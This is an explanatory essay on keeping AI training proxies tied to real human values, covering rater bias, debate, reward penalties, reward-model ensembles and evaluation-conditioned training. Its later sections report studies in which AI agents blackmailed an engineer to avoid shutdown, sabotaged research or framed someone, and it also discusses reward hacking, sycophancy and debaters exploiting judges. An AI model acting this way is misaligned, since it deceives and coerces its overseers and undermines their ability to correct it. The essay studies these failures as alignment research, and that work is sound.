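For *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) collected yes/no verdicts and justifications on 60 scenarios from people and from two GPT-3.5 models, then showed samples to 230 new participants. Participants preferred the human justifications when the question had no moral content, such as when to buy a computer, but preferred the models' justifications in dilemmas that required direct personal action, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar.

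None of this shows that the models' ethics were better. The ratings are human judgments, so if raters share a liking for confident or reassuring advice, they will rate it higher whether or not it is sound. Chatbot developers also often train models on people's preferences, so a high rating may partly reflect how well that training worked.

Raters who judge one answer at a time also cannot see whether a model treats similar cases alike. A rater may admire a reply that tells a woman to inform her brother of his wife's affair, without knowing that the same model advises silence when the husband is the one having an affair. Similarly, Garcia and colleagues found that one of their models was far more sensitive than people were to whether the decision-maker acted directly, by pushing someone, or indirectly, by diverting the boxcar. Philosophers dispute how much that difference should matter, but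 a rater reading a single justification could not see how strongly the model's verdicts depended on it.

A high rating is still some evidence that an answer is good. People can often recognise a good point they would not have thought of themselves, and an answer that many raters find thoughtful is less likely to contain an obvious blunder. Ratings are therefore better for ruling out errors like the one about genocide than for finding the kind Piper thought would remain.

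Participants in the 230-person study agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, even after the researchers disguised the AI's style by shortening its answers and adding typing errors. This suggests that fluent reasons do not always make people less critical. But because this suspicion depends on who people think wrote the answer, it lowers their agreement with good AI answers as well as bad ones and does not help them find the mistakes.

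### When the mistake is the checker's

A checker may also mark a right answer as wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first counted several more of GPT-6 Astra's physics answers as errors. When they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected the mistakes, Astra's answer turned out to be right in every case.

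*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Its auditors examined 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test, for which the graders had rejected a model's answer. They attributed 86 rejections to errors in the test, four to the grader and eight to the model. Leaving out the faulty questions raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol from 47 to 79 per cent. In a second collection, on condensed matter, 30 of the 50 questions contained errors.

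This is strong evidence against assuming that better systems only make mistakes that are harder to find. As systems improve, a growing share of their disagreements with a checker may come from the checker's mistakes, and investigating those disagreements can correct the checker. But without a disagreement, people have no prompt to investigate, so they miss a system's wrong answer when it matches an expert's wrong solution. A model trained to predict the expert's answers is more likely than others to make the same mistake.

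Some answers can be checked without an expert. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the "dying percolation conjecture" about randomly connected grids. They cite a guide to a version of the proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Such a proof doesn't have to persuade anyone, because if Lean accepts it, each step follows from earlier ones, however much more the system knows than its users. Lean checks almost exactly what mathematicians want, a valid proof, so a persuasive system has hardly any gap to exploit. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture they meant, but that statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Training on such a check also removes errors in reasoning whether or not a person would have noticed them, so the assumption behind the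 21 per cent does not hold.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Progress on tasks with checkable answers may be a poor guide to progress on open-ended ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". Chandra and colleagues make a similar distinction in physics between choosing a worthwhile question and then doing a calculation whose answer can be checked. In their experience, AI agents did not yet share physicists' taste in problems, though the researchers acknowledge they could not quantify this.

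Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write down their research questions, and gave agents six days to investigate them. The same researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, as R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports. The agents mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced.

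The experts easily found these errors. They criticised weak experiments and unsupported conclusions, and one found the writing so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done. This counts against the idea that errors on open-ended tasks are always hidden. But these reviewers had already spent months on the same questions, which few checkers do. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers' own summary, the reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach. The researchers call their findings tentative because there were only two papers.

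The automatic reviewers that the agents used while working were more lenient than the experts. They raised many of the issues that the experts later raised, but the agents' reviews of their own drafts mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. The agents also gave too much weight to the most generous review tool.

A larger study, described in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, shows the same weakness of reading without testing. Over 12 weeks, 936 AI agents each published a study. In blind comparisons, their papers scored higher than recent human ones on rigour and clarity but lower on novelty and significance. However, agents that evaluated only the text often overlooked errors in the experiments' code. Running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed, so the papers could look more rigorous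 than the work behind them.

Checkers usually receive moral judgments as text. They can test some of the facts behind a judgment, for example by comparing a care home's bathing log with its water meter. But they can't run code to find out whether three missed baths amount to neglect or whether a sister should report an affair, and no reviewer has worked out the answer beforehand. A well-written but mistaken answer to such a question could pass every check used in training.

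## Ways to keep the proxy tied to the target

Developers can revise a proxy as circumstances change, or add explicit rules to a trained predictor, as Delphi's developers did. Other proposals address the human judgments used for training, how hard a system pursues the predicted judgments, or what it learns while doing so.

### Judging after the consequences are known

The first step is to give judges more facts and the time to study them. An inspector who sees the water meter readings, for example, can catch a forged bathing log. But some facts aren't available yet when the judgment is made. A couple choosing a house an hour from work can't yet know what living with the commute will be like.

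Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a way to give raters information about outcomes earlier, using chatbots that give shopping advice. A customer who rates a chatbot right after a conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot can influence that guess, so training on these ratings rewards it for raising the customer's hopes.

Their method has a simulated customer judge the chatbot's advice after seeing a simulated outcome. Suppose the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and asks the chatbot about three models. Only the chatbot can see all their features. After the customer decides whether to buy, another language model simulates what happens next, for instance that the new television turns out not to be 8K. The customer then compares this conversation with another one and picks the better one. The simulated outcome does not depend on how the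 chatbot described the television, so a rosy description cannot improve it.

The researchers trained one version of a small Llama model on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings. A larger Llama model played the customers, so the training used no human ratings. Then 200 people tried the finished chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the buyer's requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when a suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8.

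| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers with regrets | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. Training with hindsight also helped outside shopping. On a general test of whether a model makes things up, the untrained model scored 0.44, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.43, and the one trained with hindsight 0.50.

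This method suits shopping unusually well because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and the researchers told participants what to look for. But if a simulation overrated some choices, the chatbot could learn to recommend them. Moral choices are also harder to evaluate in hindsight. A woman who tells her brother about the affair can later report what happened, but not what would have happened if she had stayed silent, and the outcome doesn't settle how much his distress should count against his right to know.

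### Critics and debates

Judges sometimes miss a flaw that is visible to them, as the programmers missed most of the silent defects in their agent's code. A *critic* is a second model that lists an answer's weaknesses before a person judges it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. It is unclear whether critics improve faster than answers become harder to criticise.

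In a *debate*, two equally capable models defend opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this in five experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few non-specialists know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about their subject.

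Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. In a comparison condition, a single model argued for one of the statements, which could be the false one. The researchers also calculated how groups would have done by voting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Condition | Before | After |
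|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Single model arguing for one answer | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Group vote after a debate | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

Debate clearly improved on people's first answers, unlike advice from one model. But an accuracy of 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent that guessing would give, and the result for related questions could easily be chance. Participants who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for everyone. An earlier study on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that accuracy rose by 6.9 per cent after a debate, and that it fell by 1.3 per cent after advice from a single model.

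In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, small groups discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, but this did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. This is weak evidence against deliberation about ethics, because the questions were factual and nobody in the groups was an expert on them. People discussing a moral question can offer each other useful experiences and objections without being experts.

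Training a model takes many thousands of judgments, so developers would like AI judges to make them. Debate had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, which might be chance, and a very small Gemma model fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues also cite two experiments that used debate in training. In one, debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback, and in the other, the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

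Judges' own habits affect any such arrangement. *Confirmation bias* (2025) stresses how hard it is to help people who know that an AI system is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." On a moral question, there may also be no false side to expose. A debate about the affair could bring out a fact or consideration the woman had missed, but her own values would still decide the winner, and a debater could win by telling her what she wanted to hear.

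### Limiting the pressure

Even careful judgments contain errors, and a search for high scores will find them. Developers can therefore stop training early, or charge the model for moving away from a trusted one, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. With the KL divergence as the measure of distance, training then maximises

average reward − λ × KL

where λ is the price of distance. The best solution to this problem has a simple form. It multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A high price leaves the model almost unchanged, while a low one concentrates it on the highest-scoring answers.

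Suppose the advice service trains its model this way, with independent, normal values and errors that each have a variance of 1, as before. If λ is 1, the average rating rises by 2 and the KL divergence is 1. If λ is 0.5, the rating rises by 4 and the divergence is 4. Half of each rise is true value and half is error. Lowering λ to 0.5 doubles the gap but also gives the woman better advice, so in this well-behaved case the limit only makes her advice worse. The limit helps when the answers that the predictor misjudges are those far from the original model.

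Gao and colleagues' experiments showed that such answers are common enough to matter, but that the penalty did little more than early stopping would have. Both methods need somebody to decide where to stop, and the ratings can't guide that decision because they keep rising. The service would need a separate measure, such as careful human judgments of a few hundred replies at each stage of training, and would stop when that measure began to fall.

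The distance also measures changes in probability without considering harm. If training raised the chance of one very harmful reply from one in a million to one in a thousand, and left the other replies in their original proportions, the KL divergence would be about 0.006. OpenAI typically saw the true objective begin to fall at a divergence of about 10, so almost any practical limit would allow this change.

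### Groups of reward models

A penalty on distance discourages every unfamiliar answer, including the good ones. Developers can be more selective by training several reward models, for example on different samples of the comparisons, and penalizing only the answers that the models score differently. The simplest rule is to give each answer the lowest of its scores.

| | Scores from four reward models | Average | Lowest |
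|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.05 | 2.9 |
| Reply B | 1.0, 2.0, 5.0, 6.0 | 3.50 | 1.0 |

Reply B has the higher average score, but reply A has the higher minimum score. The models' scores for B vary widely, which suggests that the training data contains little information about replies like it, so its high scores may be accidents. A system trained to maximise the minimum score has to find replies that every model rates highly, which is harder to do by exploiting a quirk in one model.

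Taking the lowest of four models' scores protects against errors that differ between the models but not against errors they share. If all four learned from raters who like flattery, they all score a flattering reply too high, so the lowest score is too high as well. Using models from different companies helps only partly, because accurate models tend to make similar mistakes even then.

Carro and colleagues' panels of AI judges offer indirect evidence that a panel's variety matters more than its size. The researchers had told some judges in each panel to hold a mistaken belief, which kept accuracy low. When panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, a change that could be chance. In seven-member panels that drew on five different models and a range of personas, it rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Enlarging panels from three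 judges to seven made no significant difference. However, these judges were choosing between two statements, and nobody was training a model against their scores.

### Keeping disagreement visible

Reward models usually disagree because they lack data, but people may disagree because they have different values, which more data won't reconcile. A single score hides such disagreement. If 60 of 100 raters prefer reply A to reply B, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A about 0.41 points ahead, whether everyone leans slightly towards A or 60 people insist on A and 40 find it offensive.

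To preserve disagreement among raters, developers have to store each rater's answers separately, record some information about the rater, and train the model to predict how answers will split. Such a model could show how opinion on abortion divides, whereas Delphi gave a single verdict. It could also predict how each group of raters would answer, so that users could see whose view a verdict reflects.

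Pressing for a single answer can lose information even on factual questions. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three Claude judges to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent during the discussion, mostly in panels where the majority had been instructed to hold the correct belief. In panels made up of one model, judges in the minority also gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Voting without discussion avoided the loss.

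Predicting how people divide still doesn't determine what to do. Suppose 60 per cent of people rate reply A at 9 out of 10 and reply B at 6, while the other 40 per cent rate A at 1 and B at 5. The averages are 5.8 for A and 5.6 for B, so a service that maximises the average sends A, while one that tries to keep its least satisfied users as happy as possible sends B. The designers have to choose between these rules, and that choice is a moral judgment. Talat and colleagues would add that the 40 per cent should have a say in it.

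### Reaching past the evaluator

Other methods start from flawed feedback and aim to produce a model that does better than its teachers. Some evidence suggests this can happen without special effort. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites experiments by Burns and colleagues (2023), in which strong models trained on the answers of weaker ones corrected some of their teachers' mistakes. A plausible explanation is that the strong model already has the right concept, which is simpler to fit than random errors. But a consistent error, such as always agreeing with the user, is also simple to fit, so the model learns it.

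The method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* attaches a description of the evaluator to every training example. The model can then learn that gullible and strict evaluators give different rewards. When developers deploy the model, they describe a better evaluator than any in the training data and hope the model extends the pattern.

The clearer of the two experiments used one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and a small Qwen model had to say whether it was correct. The rewards depended on a number s, which represented the evaluator's gullibility.

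| The model's reply | User's sum is right | User's sum is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 1 or s, whichever is larger | s |
| "Incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so some evaluators rewarded agreeing with a wrong sum more than correcting it. Without a label giving the evaluator's s, a model can only respond to the average. If s is spread evenly, that average is 1, and the model gets the same reward for agreeing with a mistaken user as for correcting them. A label lets it learn which evaluators reward correction more. The researchers then tested the model with a label for an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, a level absent from training.

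Models wrongly agreed with the user 47.9 per cent of the time when trained without labels and 47.6 per cent when trained with shuffled labels. With correct labels, the rate fell to 21.6 per cent and accuracy rose from 51.5 to 73.8 per cent. The average combines six training runs that learned to follow the labels with three that stayed sycophantic.

The other experiment trained a small Llama model on articles written from four political standpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, each labelled with its standpoint. When asked for unbiased writing after training, the model was even-handed in 64.8 per cent of cases, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The original model, before training on any of the articles, was even-handed in 82.0 per cent of cases, though it refused to answer far more often. The labels therefore undid part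 of the damage from the biased data. The grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, came from the same family as the model that wrote the articles, which may have made the result look better than it was.

Both experiments are small, and the test conditions were not far from the training ones. In the sums, half the range of s already rewarded honesty, so the model only had to continue a trend it had seen. The method also depends on developers knowing how their evaluators differ. They can label which inspectors see only paperwork and which also see the water meter, but not a prejudice that every evaluator shares and nobody has noticed, and the model's idea of an ideal evaluator may contain it too.

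Some researchers try to do without evaluators. Alizadeh and colleagues, who searched for sets of answers that fit together, showed that this can recover most of the Norm Bank's verdicts. Burns and colleagues (2022) looked for the answers inside the model, in its activations. They took a statement and its negation, such as "the home neglects its residents" and "the home does not neglect its residents", and trained a probe to give each a probability of being true. Calling these p₊ and p₋, the penalty for each pair is

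(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first part of the penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when either probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.9 and 0.8, which contradict each other, give 1.13. The calculation uses no human labels, so labeling errors can't affect it.

The weakness is that truth isn't the only thing that is consistent in this way. An inspector who thinks the home is neglectful will also reject the claim that it isn't, so a probe could settle on the inspector's opinion and earn just as low a penalty. For a moral question, the probe could also settle on the verdict that most people in the training text would give, which would pass the test even if it were a prejudice, as long as it was consistent. Somebody must also check a few known cases to find out whether a high number means true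 or false.

### Teaching reasons as well as verdicts

Two models can give the same verdicts in training for different reasons, then give different verdicts later. Training on the reasons as well as the verdicts might narrow the range of reasons a model could learn. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), mostly on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

Kutasov and colleagues tested the model in three invented situations where it worked as an independent agent and could reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong. In one, it could blackmail an engineer over an affair to avoid being shut down. In the other two, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained the model on different materials and measured how often it still misbehaved, averaged over the three situations. Amounts are in tokens.

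| Training material | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar situations, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model reasoning about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% or less |

Surprisingly, the training in the second row hardly helped, even though every example showed the model resisting the temptation in a situation very like the test. Choosing the examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for ordinary training worked even worse. The researchers think this reward model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such situations. If so, it is a fair example of a proxy that works in ordinary conversations but fails in a new setting.

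In the advice examples, by contrast, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Claude wrote the scenarios and the first replies, then rewrote each reply with the relevant part of its *constitution* in view. The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and according to *Living constitutions* (2026) it gives an argument for every value and rule. Most of the improvement came from the rewriting. When the researchers left it out, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, little better than with no extra training. The quality of the reasoning was evidently what carried over, since advice with poorer reasoning had almost no effect.

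Training on advice also helped outside the three situations. Training on similar situations did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate, broader automated audit, while the model trained on advice did best on an older version of that audit. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Although these never mentioned the test, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

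Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that this training would stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward, and they say they do not fully understand why the documents work. After the training, the model also gave different answers about "what Claude thinks" and "what you think", so it had learned the character without fully adopting it. The researchers also tried many versions of their data and kept those that scored best. This selection turned the test into a proxy, though the separate audit gives some protection.

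Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of its models, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues saw the same narrow effect when they trained on cases like the test. Their better result shows that narrow effects aren't inevitable, but it covers only one family of misbehaviour in models that Anthropic has since replaced.

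Lindsey also reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so a developer who wants to know whether a model acts on the reasons it was taught can no longer rely on its explanations and may have to look at its activations.

None of this training corrects the differences between the constitution and what people value. Even a model that learned every argument in the constitution would reproduce its writers' mistakes.

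### Checks that could reveal a gap

Developers can run some checks without knowing the correct answers. They can edit a case in a way that changes its meaning, as Schröder and colleagues did with the beard and the prisoners, and see whether the verdict changes. They can also change something irrelevant and see whether the verdict stays the same. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that AI judges that check answers against a rulebook can fail the second test. In one case, a chatbot had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given the rule within OpenAI's full list.

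The inconsistency almost always made the judges more lenient, and it grew with the length of the rulebook in every model that Liao and colleagues tested. Telling the judges to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did. A developer who had tested each rule separately would have overestimated the judge's strictness. Consistency is necessary but not sufficient, since a judge can be wrong in the same way every time.

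Judgments from better-informed people provide a stronger check on the model. A regulator could send investigators to live in a few care homes for a week and compare their verdicts with the model's. The investigators should look mainly at the homes that the model rated highly, because the homes it overrates are more likely to be in that group. The developers must keep these verdicts out of training, or the model will learn to match them too.

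If investigators check n randomly chosen approved homes and find no serious neglect, the regulator can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate among approved homes is below 3/n. That limit is one home in ten after 30 visits and one in a hundred after 300.

Developers of language models face the same question about their own tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes these tests as proxies for behaviour in situations nobody can try in full. When OpenAI compared test results with real use, models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite if models behaved well only under observation. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in practice, so the test was still useful for ranking them even though its rates didn't match those in real use.

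Later outcomes are the most direct check, but a foundation sees them only for the filters it funds. To learn about the rest, it would have to fund some rejected designs at random. In the earlier example, the model turned down 740 of the 1,000 filters, and 20 of those worked well. If the foundation funded 20 rejected designs, there would be a 57 per cent chance that none of them worked well, and it might wrongly conclude that its model missed nothing. If it funded 100, that chance would fall to about 5 per cent. Finding the good designs that the model rejects would therefore mean spending most of the money on filters that don't work.
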